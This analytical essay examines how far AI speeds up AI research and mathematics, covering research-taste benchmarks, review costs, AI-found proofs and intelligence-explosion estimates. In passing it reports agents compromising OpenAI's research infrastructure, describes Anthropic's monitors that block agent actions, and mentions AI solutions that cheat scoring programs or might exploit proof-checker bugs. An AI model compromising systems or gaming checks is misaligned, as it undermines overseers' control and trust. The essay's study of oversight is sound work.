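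In the model with a fixed share of automated tasks, automating 26 percent of tasks would multiply research effort by at most 1.35 if σ is near zero, and by at most 1.8 if σ is 0.5. The true gain could be smaller because people still supervise the work that Claude leads, or larger because Claude helps with most of the rest.

### Choosing the next experiment

AI researchers use the term "research taste" for the ability to pick problems worth solving, design good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. If experimental compute is scarce, taste may matter more than the number of researchers, because a researcher who needs half as many chip-hours per result can get twice as many results from the same chips.

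In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI designs and interprets experiments once someone has chosen the problem. They created eight new tasks in AI research, such as selecting training data and training small language models. In each attempt, a "Researcher" described experiments in words, and a separate AI agent wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. Every Researcher used the same coding agent, so differences in programming skill didn't affect the comparison.

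The Researcher was either an AI model or one of 24 human experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each attempt could use a single Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours. At least two experts tried each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with whichever expert did best.

The top model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempts (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). If an expert needed 23 hours of computing to reach a certain score, Opus 5.5 could be expected to need about ten. An average attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert.

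Suppose a whole company had the same advantage because its researchers chose experiments as well as those experts do. Under Greenblatt's formula, which gives computing power an exponent of 0.45, its progress would become about 1.45 times as fast. If labour and experimental compute could barely substitute for each other (σ near zero) and compute were the scarce input, progress would become 2.3 times as fast. Better choices of experiments are therefore most valuable when compute is the bottleneck, which is also when adding researchers helps least.

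The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that, so recent models reach a given result much sooner than their predecessors did. But their final scores, regardless of how much computing they used, have doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

Experts also remained better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check for it.

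Scoring in TasteVal was accurate and usually took less than ten minutes, whereas researchers at AI companies often have to invent their own measure of progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the older Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times as efficient as the experts to 0.54 times. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The comparison also overstates the human advantage, because the experts could see the scoring method.

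### Inventing methods and judging ideas

Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model compare 540 of the models' TasteVal submissions with published research. It classified each as a standard recipe, a combination of known methods, or a known method with a modified part, and found no new components. A further search through about 1,600 experiments from the most successful attempts also found none.

The human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20 percent were standard recipes, 72 percent were combinations and 8 percent contained a modified part. TasteVal therefore gives no evidence that people are better at invention. Also, 40 hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to develop a new method.

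So far, models have improved on these tasks mainly by getting better at tuning settings and adapting known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that progress may slow if further gains require new ideas.

AI can already help decide which ideas to pursue when a program can score the results. *AIM* (Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that groups research ideas by theme, ranks them using earlier results and divides a fixed number of experiments between promising ideas and unexplored ones. On ten tasks, it reached the best competing AI system's score up to 3.1 times as fast. A program scored every attempt, so the result doesn't show whether AI can choose well when no such score exists.

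Researchers usually have to judge a proposal before anyone has run an experiment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can do this by asking them which of two AI safety proposals was better and comparing their answers with the views of experienced researchers. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another expert would agree on 77 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, and with only 92 pairs, 60 percent is barely distinguishable from guessing.

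A deeper problem with the test is that the experts may be wrong. Their answers are opinions about proposals, not results of experiments, and a model with better judgement would sometimes disagree with them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI has sometimes beaten human experts on tests that score predictions against actual outcomes. Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from TasteVal. Models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of naively guessing that the next score will equal the last one and the best accuracy that random variation allows. If the trend continues, they will close 90 percent of the gap by late 2030.

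Developers may be able to train models to judge ideas if they can find records of past judgements. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, found that eleven leading models barely beat chance when judging short pitches for management research. Models did much better after further training on journals' decisions about which papers to publish. A model trained this way learns what editors accept, which only partly overlaps with what is true or useful. It might also be a poor judge of ideas unlike anything the journals have published.

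The division of labour between people and AI at OpenAI may already be shifting. Researchers interviewed by the company complained about the agents' judgement and about low-quality AI output, or "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped to generate key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last.

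### Reviewing what agents produce

Handing a task to an agent saves time only if checking the result takes less time than doing the work. Suppose a researcher checks everything an agent produces, catches every failure and then does the failed tasks personally. Let p be the agent's success rate, and v the time needed to check a result as a fraction of the time needed to do the task. The researcher then completes tasks faster by this multiple:

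speed-up = 1 / (v + 1 − p)

The table uses OpenAI's success rates of 25 percent for work on the software that runs finished models, 46 percent for two-to-four-hour tasks as a whole and 79 percent for monitoring training runs. It also includes a hypothetical agent that always succeeds. The checking times are illustrative.

| Checking time relative to doing the task | 25% success | 46% success | 79% success | 100% success |
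|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 4.3 | 50 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 50% | 0.8 | 0.96 | 1.4 | 2 |

When agents fail often, their failures limit how much they can raise a researcher's output. As they become more reliable, the limit becomes the time spent checking their work. If checking takes half as long as doing the task, even a perfect agent only doubles the researcher's output, and an agent that succeeds 46 percent of the time slightly lowers it. This is one reason researchers would first hand over work they can check quickly.

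Researchers already have a lot of agent activity to keep track of. In October 2026, agents at OpenAI ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, according to The Rundown AI. OpenAI reported in September that people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully over the previous six months. The formula leaves out the time people spend guiding agents, so the true gains may be smaller.

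Writing more code also doesn't increase finished software in proportion. Suppose coding makes up a third of the cost of a software release and σ is 0.5. If AI tripled the amount of coding while people decided what to build, tested it and reviewed it no faster than before, the number of releases would rise by only about 30%.

Checking need not limit AI research if people leave most of the checking to AI. Anthropic wants to publish measurements of how AI agents are overseen, and by its own figures, people can look at very little of what its agents do. In August 2026, the agents made more than a billion decisions. An automatic monitor checked actions before the agents carried them out and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. Other monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and people review only the 50 or so with the highest priority.

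These monitors look for dangerous behaviour, not incorrect research results. Choi and colleagues' system includes an automatic auditor to check results. It rejects solutions that cheat the scoring program and corrects the record if the code tests a different idea from the one the system chose. Such auditors reduce the work of reviewing, but they may miss an error for the same reason that another AI made it.

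Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that automation changes both how much oversight a company needs and how much it can provide. Agents work faster than people, so they produce more to review, but they also leave detailed logs and free up people's time. Over time, researchers who no longer write code or run experiments may lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes.

### Whether the bottleneck moves

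For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers in 2024 about which parts of their work AI would take over. All of them expected automation over the next five years to focus on coding and debugging, with forming hypotheses and analysing results coming later. The table compares the interviews with the evidence from 2026.

| Part of the work | Expectation in 2024 | Evidence from 2026 |
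|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | Easier to automate | OpenAI's agents succeed at 79 percent of tasks |
| Debugging | Easier to automate | OpenAI researchers ask colleagues for technical help less often, and one support team has ended its office hours |
| Making large systems efficient | Unclear | OpenAI's agents succeed at 25 percent of complex coding tasks for running models |
| Planning experiments | Unclear | Opus 5.5 is more efficient than the best experts on well-defined problems |
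| Analysing results | Harder to automate | Models in TasteVal are worse than experts at telling real gains from random variation |
| Choosing research directions | Harder to automate | High-level planning makes up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents write |

The predicted order has held up well, but automation has come sooner than most of the eight expected. The two most optimistic expected agents to turn a researcher's description of an experiment into working code and run it within five years. The coding agent in TasteVal did this two years after they predicted it, at least for experiments that fit on one chip.

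Owen's interviewees thought debugging would be easy to automate partly because its results are easy to verify. Easy verification saves users time on checking and lets developers train a model on thousands of attempts by rewarding those that succeed. Computer-checked proofs give mathematicians an especially reliable form of verification. In AI research, Opus 5.0 was less efficient when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method. This fits the idea that easy verification helps automation, but it is weak evidence because the drop could be due to chance.

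But work that is easy to check can still be hard to do. It is easier to test whether code runs quickly and correctly than whether a research question is worth asking, yet OpenAI's agents fail most of their complex coding tasks for running models. Such work at least gives developers a clear signal to train on, so they have a better chance of automating it than of automating judgement that nobody knows how to score.

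For work with clear measures of success, the bottleneck is shifting quickly. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude does not lead fell from more than 99 percent to 74 percent in six months. At that pace it would halve about every 14 months. But two measurements are a weak basis for a trend, and companies probably automated the easiest work first. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks, much as in the model of Aghion and colleagues.

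METR spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, though different analyses of the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where a shortage of human judgement would be least likely to show up. Outsiders also can't fully check the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence.

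Many AI researchers expect people's role to shrink in stages. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen described a similar path, from tools that speed up coding to autonomous AI developers. At first, human oversight would limit how much AI could speed up research. Later, AI would handle parts of a project while people set the direction, and eventually it would run whole research cycles.

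One professor expected people to be the bottleneck by that last stage and predicted that "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means". Researchers at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at AI companies. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and only 25 took part, so those with strong views may be overrepresented.

Safety gives companies a reason to keep people in charge of some decisions even if AI could make them. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In August, OpenAI added further restrictions after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement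 learning on models of that class fell by 59 percent. Researchers moved much of their work to other models, and the increase in computing power used on those models offset about 85 percent of the fall.

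## Mathematics, a field with almost no physical steps

Nearly all of a mathematician's work is thinking and writing, with no cells to grow or patients to recruit. In the models, AI can therefore speed up mathematics more than any laboratory science, with a maximum speedup of a hundredfold or more if people still do only 1 percent of the tasks. The second half of 2026 provided a rough test of this.

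### The surge of 2026

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often research papers mention them. Within six months, 32 of the top 100 went from open to resolved, during a wave of results from AI systems and from people working with them. The earlier record for a whole year was four, and the total for 1992 to 2025 was below 32. The recent pace is therefore 16 times that of the best earlier year and at least 70 times the average since 1992.

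The count includes disproofs. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, even though a computer can search for counterexamples and a single one refutes a general claim.

Mentions of a problem measure its fame more than its difficulty or importance. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) instead ranks problems by having language models compare their importance in pairs. The ranked problems also show a surge in apparent proofs. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that on October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, with apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 ranked problems.

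OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to its model and claimed full solutions to 63 percent of the 372, or about 6 percent of all those posed. A typical result took three hours of ordinary computing, which Leech and colleagues price very roughly at $100 to $1,000. Even if every failed attempt cost as much as a success, the standard runs would have cost at most about $4 million.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture from 1859 limits how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP. This result means that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute a matrix's permanent (a relative of the determinant) grows faster than any fixed power of the matrix's size.

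These gains fit the bottleneck models, but we can't infer σ from them. Suppose the seventyfold rise reflects a seventyfold rise in research effort, with no duplication and the same number of mathematicians. People can then be doing at most 1.4 percent of the tasks if σ is near zero, but could still be doing 12 percent if σ is 0.5.

AI models won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in mid-2025, but famous problems were not solved in large numbers until a year later. This delay would also be expected if a proof needs every step to work, so that an AI system that can do most of the steps adds little. But it could just mean that the models of 2026 were much better.

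The count probably exaggerates how much mathematics as a whole has sped up, because AI companies aim at famous problems. *Open Letter about the Mathathon* protests a contest at Caltech in which participants prompt AI to solve open problems, and it accuses the companies of using research mathematics as advertising.

### How a computer can do the reviewing

A long proof can take people years to check. In 2013, Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the argument grew to more than 500 pages after corrections, and that a computer did not check the whole proof until November 2026.

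Such a check requires a formal proof, which breaks the argument into steps so small that a program can test each one against fixed rules of logic. Lean is the most popular programming language for formal proofs among mathematicians, and its core program, the kernel, tests the steps. If the kernel works correctly and accepts a proof, the statement follows from the axioms, and nobody has to read the proof or trust whoever wrote it.

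Alpöge released the Riemann proof only as 17 million lines of code. According to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (2026), a prose version drafted with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages. At ten pages a day, a referee would need 68 years to read it. The volunteers behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the formal proof a day after its release. The table lists the four conditions they checked, as described in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).

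| Condition | Who or what checks it | Result for the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| The formal statement means what mathematicians mean | People | Experts had already vetted the definition in Mathlib |
| The code compiles | Computers | Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
| The code proves that exact statement | Computers | Two independent tools confirmed the match |
| Every step of the proof is valid | Computers | Several independent checkers accepted it |

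Automatic checking makes an unreliable AI system far more useful. The earlier formula for reviewing agents' work implies that an agent with a 6 percent success rate would slow a researcher down slightly, even if checking the work took only a tenth as long as doing it. If a program discards the failures instead, they use computing power but none of the researcher's time.

Until recently, writing formal proofs was a bottleneck because it took experts a great deal of tedious work. Quanta Magazine reports that in September a team of Anthropic's AI agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and that by November the company could do it in 30 hours. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can verify their own papers. Formalisation can also catch errors that human referees miss. While formalising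 the classification of finite simple groups, a vast result that no single person had fully understood, the company Axiom Math found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable.

Most of OpenAI's October results still lack the protection of a complete Lean proof. Leech and colleagues found that 42 percent had one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that OpenAI has since retracted three papers because of a sign error, and that none of the three had been checked in Lean.

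The checking programs can contain errors too. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in these programs in 2026, which raised the worry that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to. Volunteers now run several independently written checkers on important proofs, including two checkers that come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof.

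### Whether the computer checked the right statement

Even a perfect proof is worthless if it proves the wrong statement, and Lean can't check whether a statement matches what its users meant. For the Riemann hypothesis, the risk of a mismatch was small because the statement is short and uses definitions that experts had already examined. A result in a newer field may depend on many definitions that nobody has vetted.

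Even finding out which theorem the code proves can take work. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, examined the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code and found that in around 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem (quoted in theHigherGeometer, 2026). For example, one paper claims to settle a 1960 conjecture in algebra, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but someone who read only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the main theorem.

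Sometimes the original problem is unclear too. Quanta Magazine reports that Paul Erdős stated some of his hundreds of open problems ambiguously, and that the mathematician Thomas Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each. AI could propose interpretations, but a person who cares about the answer still has to say which question they wanted to ask.

This work is small compared with refereeing a long proof, since a person has to read only the statement and its definitions. It will grow if AI formalises most of mathematics. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome this but warn that doing it as quickly as possible would be more likely to cause lasting damage than merely to waste resources.

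### Whether understanding is a bottleneck or a different output

On September 11, 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration against AI companies using famous problems as benchmarks. The declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, accepts that AI can solve major problems but calls solving them "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, solving a famous problem was a sure sign of new insight. Mathematicians then discussed and simplified the argument, often for years, until students could learn it from a textbook. The medallists fear that producing true-or-false answers ever faster will damage this process.

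In *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, Anderson (2026) explains why solving problems used to be a good proxy for understanding. A mathematician spent many hours working through examples and finding out why promising guesses were wrong, and came to understand the subject along the way. Now someone can paste a problem into an AI system, add some encouragement and get a proof in an hour or two. In economic terms, proofs and understanding used to be joint products, like wool and mutton from the same sheep. AI can supply the proof alone, so the number of solved problems is now a weak measure of how well people understand mathematics.

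The Riemann proof is an extreme example. Maier says that two days after its release, nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end.

Human understanding has not been much of a bottleneck in solving problems so far, because AI has built on new results before mathematicians had time to study them. One of OpenAI's October papers proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, and four other papers in the same release cite it. Another paper in the release proved that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. That proof relies on two other new results from the release.

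Human understanding still helps. In May 2026, OpenAI published a counterexample to a 1946 geometry conjecture, and within a week human researchers had adapted its main technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder. AI also relies on ideas that people developed. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer said he was stunned to find one of his favourite techniques in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. If people stopped developing such ideas and AI could not develop them instead, progress might slow later, even though it is fast now.

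A shortage of good questions could come sooner. At the recent pace, the remaining 68 problems in djbinder's top 100 would last only about 13 months. People can invent new problems endlessly, but Tao (2026) compares relying on these to looking for drinking water in the ocean. Computing a very distant digit of pi, for example, is an open problem, but nobody expects to learn anything from it. Recognising a fruitful question takes judgement, which now comes largely from people who understand the field. AI may learn to do this too, but the October release is little evidence either way, because its model was given the problems it worked on.

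AI can also speed up understanding. By November 25, Anthropic staff and Claude had shortened the Riemann proof from 17 million lines to about 76,000. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a readable guide written with three companies' AI tools. It reached 265 pages two days after the proof came out, but it still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. In this case, explaining the proof took longer than checking it. Rubinstein's own computer checks of the original proof had finished without errors the day before the guide reached that length, though a few checks by other people were still running.

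In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies to the medallists that the meaning of understanding has always changed. He argues that mathematicians already accept results too long for any one person to absorb, and that groups of them could interpret AI's proofs in the same way. This is a fair point about how people can understand long proofs, but it doesn't make interpreting them any faster.

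Understanding is therefore mostly a separate output for someone who wants to know which statements are true, but the medallists see it as the main one. The time people have to study and explain limits how much understanding mathematics produces. The seventyfold figure does not measure how fast understanding has grown, and nobody has measured that.

### From theorems to uses, and to other fields

In most applications, people such as engineers can rely on a theorem without understanding its proof. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, values mathematics above all for its reliability in support of science, and a computer check provides that reliability.

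A proved theorem may still have little practical use. Leech and colleagues see no practical value in OpenAI's weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. It removes the need for randomness in some algorithms, but the randomized versions are already fast. A proof of the full hypothesis may also change little in practice, since thousands of published results already assume it.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knows of no direct practical implications of any of the October results, but in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) he expects some of the ideas to prove useful once people, or AI, understand them. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) raises the possibility of faster discoveries in medicine and engineering. The medallists note that mathematical ideas can take decades or centuries to become widely used tools. A few months of faster theorem-proving are therefore not yet evidence of faster economic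 growth.

Other fields without physical experiments may not speed up as much as mathematics has. Mathematics also has an automatic test of correctness and had a large stock of precisely stated problems, which made it unusually easy for companies to train AI systems and recognise their successes. Because mathematics has all of these advantages, the surge there doesn't reveal how much each one contributed. Philosophy and much of economic theory would be a better test of what happens when only the physical steps are missing, since researchers there also work mainly by thinking and writing, but no program can check their main conclusions.

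## Estimates for an explosion driven by AI software alone

AI research shares some of the advantages of mathematics, and AI progress also directly increases the supply of researchers. In autumn 2026, economists used recent data to estimate whether this feedback is strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating if the number of chips and human staff stays fixed.

### Two conditions that must both hold

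Tadepalli makes the most detailed estimate, using data to test the two requirements derived earlier for a shrinking share of human tasks. One concerns efficiency (how much research work AI does per unit of computing power) and the other automation (how many research tasks AI can do at all). The standard model merges the two, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

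Since late 2022, the staff of leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. Tadepalli assumes that software progress was steady over this period, which means that this growth in research effort was just enough to offset the growing difficulty of new ideas. If the human staff stopped growing, AI would have to supply the same growth. Progress would then speed up only if:

- Efficiency grew more than 2.4-fold a year, so that the same chips did that much more research.
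- The unautomated share shrank fast enough to raise the ceiling on research effort more than 2.4-fold a year. With σ at 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, the share would have to shrink by more than 28 percent a year.

Tadepalli writes these conditions as two ratios of continuous yearly growth rates, and an explosion requires both to exceed one:

automation returns = rate at which the unautomated share shrinks / [(1 − σ) × growth rate of research effort]

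efficiency returns = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

Efficiency returns are the r of earlier sections, applied to the cost of running AI. Tadepalli's own term for automation returns is "capability returns".

### From time horizons to the automated share

Nobody has published a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli infers the speed of automation from METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. Since 2023, the horizon of the best models has doubled every 131 days, or about 2.8 doublings a year.

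Part of this growth came from larger training runs, which would not continue on a fixed stock of chips. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of the growth to better software, or about 1.3 doublings a year.

To estimate how much research each doubling automates, Tadepalli uses 96 METR tasks that skilled professionals completed while being timed. Three quarters of the tasks take less than 1.3 hours, but those longer than four hours account for 74 percent of the total working time. For these longer tasks, Tadepalli assumes a Pareto distribution, as Korinek and Suh do in one of their scenarios, so each doubling of the horizon automates the same fraction of the remaining work. The data suggest that this fraction is about 60 percent.

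With 1.3 doublings a year, better software alone would shrink the unautomated share by about 69 percent a year, far more than the required 28 percent. The estimate for automation returns is 3.45.

### Why efficiency looks like the tighter limit

Tadepalli's central estimate is that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while staff grows 2.4-fold. Efficiency returns are therefore 1.07, and in the model, lowering them by about 6 percent would rule out an explosion.

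On these numbers, machines take over human tasks more than fast enough, and a shortage of AI labour is a more likely obstacle to an explosion than the tasks left to people. Each doubling of cumulative research raises the ceiling set by the human tasks about 11-fold but makes AI only 2.1 times as efficient, and AI that can do more tasks still has to do them all on the same chips. This is surprising because the debate about bottlenecks is largely about the tasks that people will keep.

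Both estimates are very uncertain. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from a plausible range. In 95 percent of them, automation returns were between 0.60 and 8.22, and efficiency returns were between 0.45 and 2.52.

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 49% |
| Only automation is fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency grows fast enough | 7% |
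| Neither condition holds | 7% |

Tadepalli warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to span the published evidence. Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80 percent of simulations, which is a more robust result.

The outcome also depends most on the speed of efficiency progress. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent of the fastest fifth. But estimates of this speed vary widely. The table shows what efficiency returns would be if each estimate were correct. Tadepalli averages the first four, giving half the weight to the first. The last is a newer estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

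| Measure of efficiency | Gain per year | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2 times | 1.36 |
| Compute needed to train language models to a fixed performance | 2.7 times | 1.15 |
| Compute needed to train image-recognition models to a fixed performance | 2.5 times | 1.07 |
| Language-model improvements that help equally at every scale | 1.1 times | 0.10 |
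| All stages of developing language models | 10 times | 2.7 |

Only the estimate based on the cost of running models directly measures how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can support, and it comes from a few open models over about a year and a half. The lowest estimate leaves out improvements that became more valuable as training runs grew. If AI researchers with fixed chips could find only improvements that work equally well at every scale, efficiency would grow far too slowly for an explosion. Without the lowest estimate, Tadepalli's average would give efficiency returns of about 1.26.

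### Testing the calibration

Tadepalli counts only the chips that run AI researchers and acknowledges that the model leaves out experimental compute. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate that computing accounts for about two thirds of what leading companies spend on research. If σ between cognitive labour and experimental compute is one, holding that compute fixed cuts the effective returns to a third, which would lower Tadepalli's figure from 1.07 to 0.36. A σ below one would reduce the returns further, and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* leaves open whether σ is that low. Tadepalli's model also puts no limit on parallel work.

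Another weakness of the model is that it treats length as the only source of difficulty, so AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. In OpenAI's October figures, however, its agents' success rate differed far more between kinds of work than between two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks. METR's tasks also differ from real research in having automatic scoring and a clearly defined goal. Choosing a research direction may be harder to automate than a week of programming, even if it takes only an afternoon.

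Anthropic's internal index provides a rough check on Tadepalli's inputs. At the pace between the index's two measurements, the share of research that Claude does not lead would shrink by about 44 percent a year. Tadepalli's inputs imply a decline of 92 percent a year, including the effect of larger training runs. If software accounts for 46 percent of the change at Anthropic too, automation returns there would be about 0.8, which is too low for an explosion.

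The pace may increase now that AI can do longer tasks. But the automation condition may be harder to meet than 3.45 suggests, and human tasks could still be the tighter limit.

The calibration also assumes that the trend continues until the last tasks are automated. Tadepalli fits the distribution to only 15 tasks longer than four hours, the longest of which takes 18.5 hours, whereas research projects can take months or years. If the distribution were fitted to all tasks longer than one hour, each doubling of the horizon would automate only about 30 percent of the remaining work, and automation returns would be about 1.4. The simulations cover this possibility, but they all assume that the same pattern holds for tasks of any length.

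The model may underestimate the chance of an explosion because it does not fully capture the effect of AI becoming much better than any person at choosing research directions. It would count this only as greater efficiency at one task. Tadepalli notes that other forecasts rely heavily on such superhuman judgement.

### How much each better model speeds up research

Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether AI already speeds up its own development enough to sustain an acceleration. In the feedback loop they study, better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and the added effort produces better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if each cycle produces a larger improvement than the one before.

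Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one unit more than Opus 4.7. Doubling the efficiency of training adds about 4.5 units. They set r to 1 because they estimate that software efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling every year. For an explosion, those 4.5 units must then at least double research effort, so each unit must raise research productivity by roughly 15 percent.

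The actual figure has been about 9 percent. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 units higher, and in a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 units is 9 percent per unit. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

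Even 9 percent is probably too high. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and faster engineers do not speed up the parts of research that depend on other inputs. In a METR survey, technical workers reported being 1.4 to 2 times as productive with AI, which would mean only 2 to 4 percent per unit.

But an average over 16 units can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight units, each of those would have added about 19 percent, which is above the threshold. Several measurements point to a rise:

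- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the Claude models of 2025.
- OpenAI's coding agents took up a rapidly growing share of its research computing in the first half of 2026.

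None of these is a direct measure of research productivity. Engineers can merge more code without making more discoveries, and a company may give agents more computing power because it expects them to improve. Chan and colleagues still conclude that the gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

In METR's experiment with the NanoGPT speedrun, by contrast, agents found cheap ways to make training faster at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at a labour cost of about $2,500 for each 1 percent of extra speed. Spending more on agents of that quality would therefore have added little.

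Company budgets offer another way to estimate the effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite data suggesting that making AI researchers one unit more capable is worth as much as running 15 to 30 percent more of them. If a company spends its money well, the effect on total research effort is that percentage multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers. Even at 30 percent, that share would have to be about half to reach the 15 percent threshold. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on this share, although companies could easily report it.

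The threshold depends on r. If r were 1.9, it would fall from 15 to 8 percent per unit, slightly below the estimated 9 percent. The same data would then suggest that a self-sustaining acceleration had already begun.

### Why estimates of r differ

Published estimates of r for software range from below one to above one. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* provides the estimate for chess, and Forethought combines evidence from several fields.

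| Source | What improves | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chess software | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, with published papers as research effort | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, with OpenAI's staff and computing as research effort | about 0.96 | – |
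| Tadepalli | Cost of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Forethought | AI software as a whole | – | 1 to 4 |

The estimates differ partly because researchers measure research effort differently. Chess has the best data because the developers of the open-source program Stockfish record how many tests they run and how much each change improves its play. For language models, Ho and Whitfill get an r of 1.89 when they measure effort by the number of papers, but their figures for OpenAI's staff and computing imply about half that.

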